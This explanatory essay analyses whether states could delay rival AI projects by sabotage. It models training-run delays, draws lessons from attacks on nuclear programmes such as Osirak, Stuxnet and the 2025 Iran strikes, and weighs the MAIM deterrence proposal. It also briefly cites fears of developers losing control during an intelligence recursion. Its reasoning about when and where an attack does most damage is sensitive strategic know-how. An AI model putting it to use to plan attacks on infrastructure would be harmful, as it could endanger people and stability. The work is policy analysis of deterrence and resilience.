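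Gan assumes that installed computing doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year. Four times as much research computing only doubles the speed of progress, so the speed a country could achieve at a given level of AI doubles every year. Without a pause, the leading country takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

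Suppose an attack stops the leader's research for a year, but its stock of chips continues to grow. If the attack comes a months into the 18-month period, Gan's equation for progress implies that the country finishes in month:

12 × log₂(2^1.5 + 2^(a/12))

The first term in the brackets comes from the original 18 months and the second from the year without research.

| When research stops for a year | New finishing month | Delay |
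|---|---|---|
| At the start | 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| After 9 months | 26.1 | 8.1 months |
| After 17 months | 29.5 | 11.5 months |

After the early stoppage, the country does all its research twice as fast as it would have a year earlier, and recovers more than half the lost time. After the late stoppage, it has only a month of work left to speed up. The late attack therefore causes more than twice as much delay as the early one, even though no completed work is lost. The hardware example with a two-year wait for a faster site showed the same effect on a smaller scale.

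Growth in computing also helps a rival. In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has just stopped. This is because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from advances that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. If both countries first pause for a year while their computing grows, the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after a two-year pause it needs 5.7. A ten-month stoppage would therefore leave the leader ahead if there had been no pause, but not after either pause.

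These results depend on deliveries continuing through the stoppage, which may well happen after a cyberattack or after damage to one site in a large country. If the attack also stopped the country's computing from growing for the year, the delay in the table would be 12 months at every date. If it permanently reduced the growth of computing, the early attack would again cause the longer delay.

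## What do attacks on nuclear programmes show?

States have attacked one another's nuclear programmes since the Second World War, and writers on AI sabotage often cite these attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development by force. MIRI gives Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment, as a reason to expect sabotage to slow an AI project without stopping it.

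Nuclear programmes are a useful comparison because, like AI training projects, they have both a stock and a capacity. The stock is the material already produced, which stores past work much as a checkpoint does. The capacity is the plants and machines that produce more. The attacks in the table affected the two very differently.

| Attack | Effect on capacity | Effect on stock |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy water in Norway, 1943–44 | Plant damaged, repaired, then given up | Partly lost at the plant, most of the rest lost in transit |
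| Osirak, 1981 | Reactor destroyed before it ran | No plutonium to lose, delivered fuel survived |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | About a tenth of the centrifuges | None |
| Iran, from June 2025 | Three enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged | Probably little, but unverified |

### Heavy water in Norway

German physicists needed heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons, for the reactor they were trying to build. Their only source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos destroyed the equipment that concentrated the heavy water and about half a tonne of the heavy water itself. The plant was working again within months. After American bombers attacked it in November, the Germans gave up production there and decided to move the remaining stock to Germany. In February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across a lake.

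The loss of the ferry was harder to recover from than the commando raid because Germany no longer had a plant to replace the lost heavy water. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it lost its only checkpoint soon after losing its machines.

There is no useful estimate of how long the attacks delayed a German bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had decided in 1942 to stop the bomb project, but the Allies kept the signs of this secret and ignored them. The attacks therefore held up reactor experiments that were unlikely to lead to a weapon during the war.

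### The Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. The reactor had not yet started operating, so it had produced no plutonium, and Iraq lost only the capacity to produce it. Iraq still had the enriched fuel that France had delivered. In 1990, it began a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel, but the Gulf War cut the programme short.

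Estimates of the delay depend on what Iraq's reactor was for. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, concludes that Iraq wanted it to gain know-how that it could later use in a larger reactor free of international inspections. On this view, the raid deprived Iraq of a place to learn rather than a source of weapons material. According to a summary on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Dan Reiter judges that the attack did not substantially delay Iraq's programme and may even have hastened it.

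### Stuxnet

Stuxnet made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant fail while their operators looked for other causes. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has confirmed this. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet affected about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

Ralph Langner, a German security specialist who analysed the worm, estimated in 2010 that it had set Iran back two years. That is probably too high for the programme as a whole, because Iran replaced the broken machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

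Stuxnet's damage was hidden, but it was easier to recover from than hidden damage to a training run, because a broken centrifuge does not spoil uranium already enriched and stored. A fault in a training run can pass into every later checkpoint.

MIRI expects a similar attack on AI chips to reach only some of them, because organisations use different kinds of hardware and could switch it off once they noticed the attack. MIRI also draws on tabletop exercises in which players acting for the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides' projects but did not stop them. These few games are weak evidence, as MIRI acknowledges.

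### Enriched uranium as stored work

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the two. Each machine raises the share of uranium-235 slightly, so a plant passes the gas through many centrifuges in turn. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If x is the share of uranium-235 in a batch, each kilogram has the value:

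V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x/(1 − x))

The work needed to turn F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste is the value that comes out minus the value that goes in:

Work = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

The next table applies this to one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, assuming the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Producing the kilogram takes about 193 units in total.

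| Share of uranium-235 in the stock | Kilograms needed | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 218 | 0% |
| 5% | 19 | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 98% |
| 90% | 1 | 100% |

Most enrichment work comes early because the plant has the most material to process then. By the time the uranium reaches 60%, the plant has removed more than 216 of the original 218 kilograms. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile* (2025) describes going from 60% to 90% as a short, technical step.

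Uranium enriched to 60% is like a checkpoint from about day 98 of the 100-day training run. If an attack leaves a developer with that checkpoint and a tenth of its machines, the remaining 2.4 days' worth of training takes 24 days. Without the checkpoint, the full run takes 1,000 days on the same machines. A project with nearly all its work saved can finish on very little capacity, so destroying most of its capacity delays it much less than the damage suggests.

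A small plant that could do 1,000 units of enrichment work a year would take about seven weeks to bring a tenth of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% up to weapons grade. It would take more than five and a half years to produce the same amount of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the 12-day campaign. The attacks are thought to have destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before the attacks. That is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further. In February 2026, the IAEA and Western powers believed that most of it was intact, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026).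 Diplomats said much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan that appeared to have escaped destruction.

Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards, they estimated nine months to a year, according to unnamed sources in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The midpoints of the two ranges differ by about six months. The estimate hadn't changed by May 2026, after two months of a second war that began on 28 February, partly because the new attacks concentrated on conventional military targets. The surviving stock also matters, and Ynet's report suggests that a much longer delay may require destroying or removing it.

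These figures estimate how long Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to, whereas the delay formula measures how much later a training run finishes. Iran denies that it wants a bomb, and if it never tries to build one, the strikes won't have caused any delay. The estimates also include the time needed to make the weapon itself, which a stock of enriched uranium doesn't shorten.

In November 2025, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the June strikes had delayed Iran "considerably", but that a country with enough knowledge and technology could rebuild, as CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran* reports.

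Fighting resumed in July 2026. That month, a reporter asked Donald Trump whether Iran had moved centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz. He replied that this meant nothing unless Iran had the material (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*). Israel believes that Iran has stored advanced centrifuges and part of its enriched uranium there (Yeung, 2026, *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility*). If so, Iran may have what it needs to finish enrichment at one well-protected site. On 26 November, however, Trump said the United States had seen no real activity there (Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*).

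By then, inspectors had not seen the bombed sites for more than 17 months. Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began. The IAEA said in a 13 November report that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Five days later, Grossi told the agency's board that Iran had given no information about its declared material since the June 2025 war, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

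Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much work or capacity survives. Enrichment to weapons grade might take weeks if the fourth plant works and Iran can reach its stock, but it could take far longer if Iran has to dig out the material and build a new plant. An attacker that destroys an AI data centre may have the same difficulty, because it can see the damage to the building but not whether the developer has a checkpoint elsewhere.

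### Can an attack speed a programme up?

The best-known evidence that an attack can spur a weapons programme comes from Iraq. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the Israeli raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The new programme was very inefficient, but after a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Iraq's main nuclear site.

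Amos Yadlin, one of the Israeli pilots who bombed Osirak and later head of Israel's military intelligence, sees the raid as a success. He argues that Iraq's programme never fully resumed, and neither did Syria's after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* quotes this view to reject it.

Yadlin is right about the reactor, which Iraq never replaced. The Duelfer Report, an American investigation of Iraq's weapons programmes, says the raid and Iraq's failure to replace the reactor pushed it into secret uranium enrichment by the mid-1980s (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005). So Iraq replaced the reactor programme with a more determined one. The remaining disagreement is about what Iraq would have done without the raid, which nobody can observe. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence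 that Iraq had no weapons programme before the raid makes it more likely that the raid sped up Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons.

An attack can speed a project up only if the extra effort it provokes saves more time than the lost work and the stoppage add. In the 100-day example, suppose an attack destroys all the work, training stops for 30 days, and an alarmed government then triples the computing power. After an attack on day 10, the developer finishes on day 73, or 27 days early. After an attack on day 90, it finishes 53 days late. The extra machines save about 67 days in both cases, but the late attack destroys 90 days of work instead of ten. A reaction like Iraq's is therefore a greater risk for an attacker that strikes early.

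Increasing effort after an attack also requires resources that the target was not already using. Iraq could increase its effort tenfold because it had been making little effort to build a bomb. Leading AI developers already spend as much as they can raise, so an attack might not make them try much harder. A government could still increase the effort greatly by concentrating the country's computing in one project, as in the strike model.

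### The wider record

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It found evidence that peacetime attacks delayed the target country's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attacker missed the facility or didn't know where the important sites were.

The attacks that worked came well before a nuclear threat was imminent. Kreps and Fuhrmann call this a paradox, because such early strikes are the hardest to justify under international law. The pattern is only weak evidence that an attacker should strike an AI project early too. The peacetime record consists of two raids, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and scholars still dispute whether the first caused any useful delay.

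Why those raids worked may matter more than when they happened. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, an article about whether bombing Iran would succeed, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) point out that Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place and depended on foreign help, and that France refused to assist Iraq after the raid. Iran had spread out its programme, may have had secret sites, and had enough trained people to rebuild fairly quickly.

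*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* also considers the target's willingness to continue its programme. A state at an early stage may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one with advanced technology can rebuild faster and has officials and scientists with a stake in doing so. An attack may also persuade its leaders that they need a weapon to prevent another attack.

For AI, this reasoning applies to the age of a country's whole programme, not to how far a training run has progressed. A leading developer on day 10 of a run already has experienced staff, working code and results from earlier models, so it resembles Iran more than Iraq in 1981. A country building its first large data centre with foreign chips and engineers would be closer to the Iraqi case, and an early attack might persuade it or its suppliers to give up.

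### Where the comparison fails

Iran can divide its 440.9 kilograms of uranium among several sites, but it can't make another 440.9 kilograms without repeating the work, whereas a developer can copy a checkpoint without repeating the training. An attack that destroys or removes all the uranium sends the programme back to an earlier stage, but destroying a checkpoint achieves little if another copy exists. Work should therefore survive attacks on AI projects much more often than attacks on nuclear programmes, provided that developers store copies away from the training site.

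Enriched uranium keeps its value longer than a checkpoint does, though. Uranium enriched ten years ago saves as much work as uranium enriched yesterday, because the physics of separation hasn't changed and centrifuges improve slowly. A checkpoint can be worth little after a long outage because training methods have improved, as in the retraining example. Destroying accumulated work may therefore delay an AI project less than a nuclear one, especially when the AI project also has to wait for new machines.

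A nuclear programme that loses centrifuges has to build most of the replacements itself or buy them secretly, and foreign suppliers may withdraw after an attack. AI developers buy accelerators on a commercial market and can rent them from other companies, so recovery is easier for a developer with money and access to suppliers. The nuclear cases are a closer guide to how a country under sanctions would recover. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, which would leave even a rich developer in a similar position.

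The nuclear record also contains few cases, and the attackers chose their targets. They may have struck where success looked likely, or where they had already failed to stop the programme in other ways, so the average result is a poor guide to how the next attack would turn out. Estimates of the delay remain uncertain even decades later. For Iran, the most recent and most closely watched case, the estimate comes from anonymous officials, and inspectors haven't been able to check what survived.

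## Would an attacker gain by waiting?

The successful attacks on nuclear programmes came early, but a state that wants to slow an AI project may have reasons to wait. If the developer keeps no safe copies, each day of training adds to what an attack can destroy. Waiting also gives the attacker time to find out what its rival is building and why. But if it waits too long, the project may finish, or the developer may protect the site better or copy the model to places the attacker can't reach.

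### A rule for waiting

Let h be the chance, on any one day, that the project passes out of the attacker's reach. Let D be the delay an attack would cause if it came today, and D′ the amount by which that delay grows each day. By waiting a day, the attacker increases the possible delay by a proportion D′/D, but runs a risk h of being unable to cause any delay at all. Waiting therefore pays as long as:

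D′/D > h

This rule is an illustration, not a published model. It assumes that the attacker wants the longest average delay and that h is the same every day.

Suppose an attack on day t would destroy all the work but leave the machines intact, and restarting takes 10 days. The delay D is t + 10 days and grows by one day each day, so D′/D is 1/(t + 10). If h is 2%, waiting benefits the attacker until day 40, when 1/(t + 10) has fallen to 0.02. The table shows the delay multiplied by the chance that the project is still in reach.

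| Day of attack | Delay if the project is in reach | Chance that it is | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 days | 100% | 10 days |
| 10 | 20 days | 82% | 16 days |
| 40 | 50 days | 45% | 22 days |
| 90 | 100 days | 16% | 16 days |

An attack on day 90 would do the most damage, but it would come too late about five times in six, so on average it would achieve no more than an attack on day 10.

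The best day to attack in this example is 1/h − H, where H is the recovery time in days, so a longer recovery makes the best day earlier. If recovery takes 30 days, the best day is day 20. If it takes 50 days or more, the attacker gains most by striking at once, because another day of training adds little to a delay that is already long. If an attack would put a data centre out of action for six months, waiting helps the attacker only if h is below about 0.6% a day. An attacker therefore has the most reason to wait when the attack would destroy files but leave the machines intact.

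If copies of all the work survive, the delay stays at 10 days, so waiting doesn't increase the damage. If the developer would also have to continue on slower machines, the delay shrinks as the run goes on, and the attacker loses in both ways by waiting.

Incomplete copies also have this effect. If a fraction f of the work survives, the best day to attack is day 50 − 10/(1 − f). That is day 30 if half the work survives, and day 0 if four-fifths does.

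The rule's least realistic assumption is that h is constant. If the attacker knew that a run would end on day 100 and saw no other risk in waiting, it would strike just before then. Some attackers also need a minimum delay rather than the longest average delay. A state that is 60 days behind gains little by attacking on day 40, which would cause a 50-day delay. It has to wait until day 50, when the chance that the project is still in reach has fallen to 36%. If the work is safely backed up, this kind of attack never causes a 60-day delay, so the state would have to give up or attack something else.

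### What the attacker can learn

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND considers how states might avert preventive attacks on AI development. By the standard definitions he refers to, preventive war means fighting now because fighting later looks worse. A state that thinks this way has to judge what its rival will do with a system that doesn't exist yet.

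Suppose a state believes there is a 30% chance that its rival is making a bid for dominance. Stopping such a bid is worth 100 arbitrary units to the state, and any attack would do it 40 units of harm through retaliation and lost trade. Attacking now is worth 0.3 × 100 − 40, or −10, so the state holds back. If it will learn in 40 days whether the bid is real, and the project has a 45% chance of still being within reach of an attack then, waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.45 × (100 − 40), or about 8.

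Once the state's suspicion reaches about 55%, it does better to attack immediately than to wait, even though the rival may well be harmless. If the state could learn the truth in 10 days instead of 40, it would attack immediately only if its suspicion were above about 78%. In this example, good intelligence prevents mistaken attacks because the state has time to check first.

But learning a rival's present aims may not show how it will act later, since a government may sincerely plan to use its system peacefully and change its mind once nobody can stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war especially plausible when a country can't credibly commit not to use AGI to dominate others. Delaney considers whether the United States could build its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but suspects that it would be reluctant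 to limit itself in this way.

James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a country with AGI could not count on disarming a nuclear rival, so it could not safely invade or coerce one. If governments believed this, they would have less to gain from stopping a rival and could risk waiting. But Mueller argues that governments act on what they believe, which may be wrong.

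A state may also wait because it wants the project to succeed so that it can steal the results. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, copy the results through espionage, and expect to put the technology to better use.

Competition among several projects adds another reason to wait. Economists model such races as contests in which competitors can put resources into improving their own performance or holding others back. In a simple version, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If a leader puts in 60 units and two smaller rivals put in 20 each, a rival that halves the leader's effort through sabotage raises its own chance of winning from 20% to about 29%. Halving the other small rival's effort instead would raise it only to about 22%.

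An attacker that knows who is ahead can raise its chance of winning by about 9 percentage points, compared with an average of about 5 if it doesn't know and picks a target at random. Waiting to find out is therefore worthwhile, but only for about three weeks if the target has a 2% chance each day of passing out of reach. Sabotaging the leader also raises the other small rival's chance to 29%, and that rival spends nothing and risks no retaliation. Each small rival would therefore prefer that the other attack, so both may wait too long.

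### The MAIM proposal

MAIM is the best-known attempt to build a policy on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state making a bid for AI dominance must expect rivals to sabotage its project "before it nears completion". Completion here means reaching superintelligence, not finishing one training run, so several runs could end while rivals still had time to sabotage the project.

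The main trigger for sabotage would be what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They fear that it could make the developer lose control of what it had built and give the developer's country a large lead. They think a rival should wait for evidence that a project is this dangerous, but act before it succeeds.

The response would begin with mild measures and become more severe if the target carried on. MIRI summarises the steps as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks and, finally, wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether stronger ones are necessary.

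Going through the whole ladder also takes time. A state that waits two weeks after each of the first three steps reaches the fourth six weeks after it started. At an h of 2%, the chance that the project is still in reach by then is about 43%. A state that wants to use all four steps therefore has to start early, when it has less evidence.

Delaney separates the proposal's prediction from its recommendation. The prediction is that threats or acts of sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that the United States and China should advance slowly together, each able to sabotage the other, as the safest way forward. Sabotage might be likely without being desirable, or the reverse.

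### Would the warning come in time?

MIRI thinks a recursion is about the latest possible trigger for an attack. AI systems take over a little more of the research each month, so a country could approach full automation without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack. Once it got there, its rivals might have very little time to act. MIRI also thinks it is circular to argue that a threat of sabotage could make a country open its projects to inspection, because the rival would already need to know what was going on inside them for the threat to work.

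How long a rival would have is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja cite David Abecassis's argument that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that, in most projections, the process would take months to years, which would leave a rival plenty of time. They add that if a recursion proved too late a trigger, inspections could help states enforce earlier limits.

They also deny that a threat needs a precise trigger. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. This example supports them only in part, because a country knows when it is launching a cyberattack but may not know how close its own AI project is to alarming a rival.

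MIRI would put the limits much earlier, on the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can see these more easily than the contents of a training run, but countries would also give up some useful AI. In terms of the waiting rule, an attacker with an early limit has less evidence of its rival's aims but a better chance of acting in time. In the strike model, early attacks on chip production cause the longer delays, which also favours acting early.

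In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that a decisive moment will come. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to take years to produce military or economic results. On this view, a state that waits until just before its rival wins may never see that moment. He therefore expects governments to feel less pressure to strike than MAIM implies. He accepts that the pressure could return if a threshold does appear.

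### Would the threat change anything?

The threat of even a well-timed attack may not deter a state if the attack would only delay its project. MIRI concludes that the threat would have to include attacks on targets other than AI, which makes a wider war more likely. But it concedes that leaders dislike risk, and that a good chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even when the odds favoured going ahead.

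Rehman and colleagues argue that stopping is about as bad for a state as being attacked. This supports the same conclusion even if an attack would end the programme, because a state that stops is certain to lose the programme, while one that carries on loses it only if an attack comes and succeeds. If MIRI is right that an attack would only delay the programme, carrying on looks better still.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be useful even against a state determined to continue. If the danger of sabotage is tied to a recursion, the state may choose a slower and less dangerous way to develop AI. It would also have to divert money and effort from research to protection. And if it rejected inspection and protected itself heavily, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions.

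The cost of protection may be modest. In the earlier example, enough spare machines to survive the loss of one of four sites added as much as $160 million to the cost of a $480 million run. That could slow a company, but it would probably not stop a government that thought its survival was at stake. The reply is more convincing about the choice of methods, because a state that can reach its goal in two ways has good reason to avoid the one that invites attack.

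Wildeford and Delaney question whether the attacker would dare to act. A country that sabotages a nuclear power's AI projects risks retaliation, and the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They might also not recognise the danger in time, or they might threaten to attack and the United States might dismiss the threat as a bluff.

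Hendrycks and Khoja say that such criticism judges MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliating against a known attacker. Under MAIM, the sabotage itself is meant to stop the project, and it does so whether or not anyone can prove who was responsible. This answers the objection that sabotage is hard to attribute, but not the one about escalation, because a state that expects its rival to identify it as the attacker still has to fear the response. Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide or deny may also do less damage.

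However, retaliating in kind may not deter much. Mueller, drawing on the article by Rehman and colleagues, points out that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI projects in exchange for damage to the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something else, and the attacker might doubt that the leader would escalate that far over a damaged data centre.

Mazarr, who co-wrote that article, adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He worries most that each side would watch the other with growing suspicion for a moment nobody can define. The article called the possible result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think agreed steps and inspections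 would reduce the danger, but both sides would have to accept them, which is hardest when each suspects the other of trying to win.

### One estimate of the odds

Delaney reviewed this debate and put numbers on the prediction, taking the case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
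| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | About 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

The total would be 15% if each probability were 10 points lower and 39% if each were 10 points higher. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent but notes that they affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

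By his own definitions, the first two claims already include a delay to AI development of at least six months, and the chance that both are true is 42%. He describes the 25% as the chance of such a delay, but it is the chance that the United States also gives way. His estimates therefore make a serious delay from sabotage more likely than the stable balance that MAIM's supporters want. These are one researcher's judgements, with no record of similar cases to check them against.

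### How backups change the timing

Off-site copies remove the extra damage that an attacker gains by waiting. In the example of the waiting rule, they reduce the average delay caused by the best-timed attack from 22 days to 10. But they also move the best time to attack from day 40 to day 0, so a state that still wants to cause a delay has less reason to wait for evidence.

The change can be dangerous if the attacker knows about it in advance. Suppose the developer announces that it will begin storing copies off-site on day 30. An attack on day 29 would cause an average delay of about 22 days, almost as much as an attack on day 40 would have caused without the announcement. From day 30, the average delay is below six days. The announcement therefore gives the rival a reason to attack before day 30, so the likely attack comes 11 days earlier and is not much less harmful. Storing copies off-site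 from the first day would have removed this opportunity.

Backups can also lead an attacker to choose other targets. A state that needs a delay of several months can no longer get it by destroying one run's files. If it doesn't give up, it may turn to chip factories, power supplies or many data centres at once, and attacking any of these is more likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models.

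### Should projects be protected?

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that the United States also hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, strengthen likely targets and build in redundancy. In his view, the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers because each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, not because each kept threatening to strike first. If a sudden attack can't cripple a state, that state has less reason to panic and its rival has less reason to attack.

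*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, to deter conflict without slowing progress. It presents this as a way to avoid disaster however the race goes, not as a plan to win it.

Mueller describes the limits of protection in his chapter. The developer pays most of the cost of protection in advance, and an attacker can target whatever weak point remains. Reducing an attack's chance of success also deters attackers only if the attempt is expensive, and some attacks on AI would cost very little. A state might try one even with a small chance of success.

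Hendrycks and colleagues argue against strengthening projects so much that rivals can no longer stop them. They compare this restraint to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences and so remained vulnerable to each other. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that secretive, heavily protected projects would cause panic. They also doubt that protection would work soon, because the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily put underground, and defending everything else would take time and slow the developer down.

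Delaney lists what each position would mean in practice. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. The weaker security could let a rival see more of what was happening and use a cyberattack instead of missiles. Someone who prefers the race would strengthen the data centres, invest in training across several sites and promise severe retaliation, while trying to convince China that the United States did not intend to crush it.

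Protection may also change how a rival interprets the project. In the earlier example, the suspicious state switches from waiting to attacking immediately if its suspicion rises from 50% to 60%. A large underground site might cause such a rise. Ordinary backups probably would not, because developers need them anyway in case of fires and broken hardware.

Off-site copies are therefore one of the less provocative forms of protection. They leave the machines exposed, so a rival can still stop work for weeks or months, and they give the developer no new means of attack. Mueller writes that a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure", but he also finds that many resilience measures threaten nobody.

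Copies made late in a project are still a problem for MAIM. When a training run is nearly done, a rival can stop the developer from finishing it only by disabling every suitable cluster or finding every copy. A limited attack can then only delay the model. Whether that makes the world safer depends on which is more dangerous, the finished model or the war that someone might start to stop it.

Keeping projects easy to sabotage would be difficult in any case. Mueller points out that the American AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and is mostly privately owned. To keep it vulnerable, a government would have to persuade companies to give up protection they had bought to keep their own services running.
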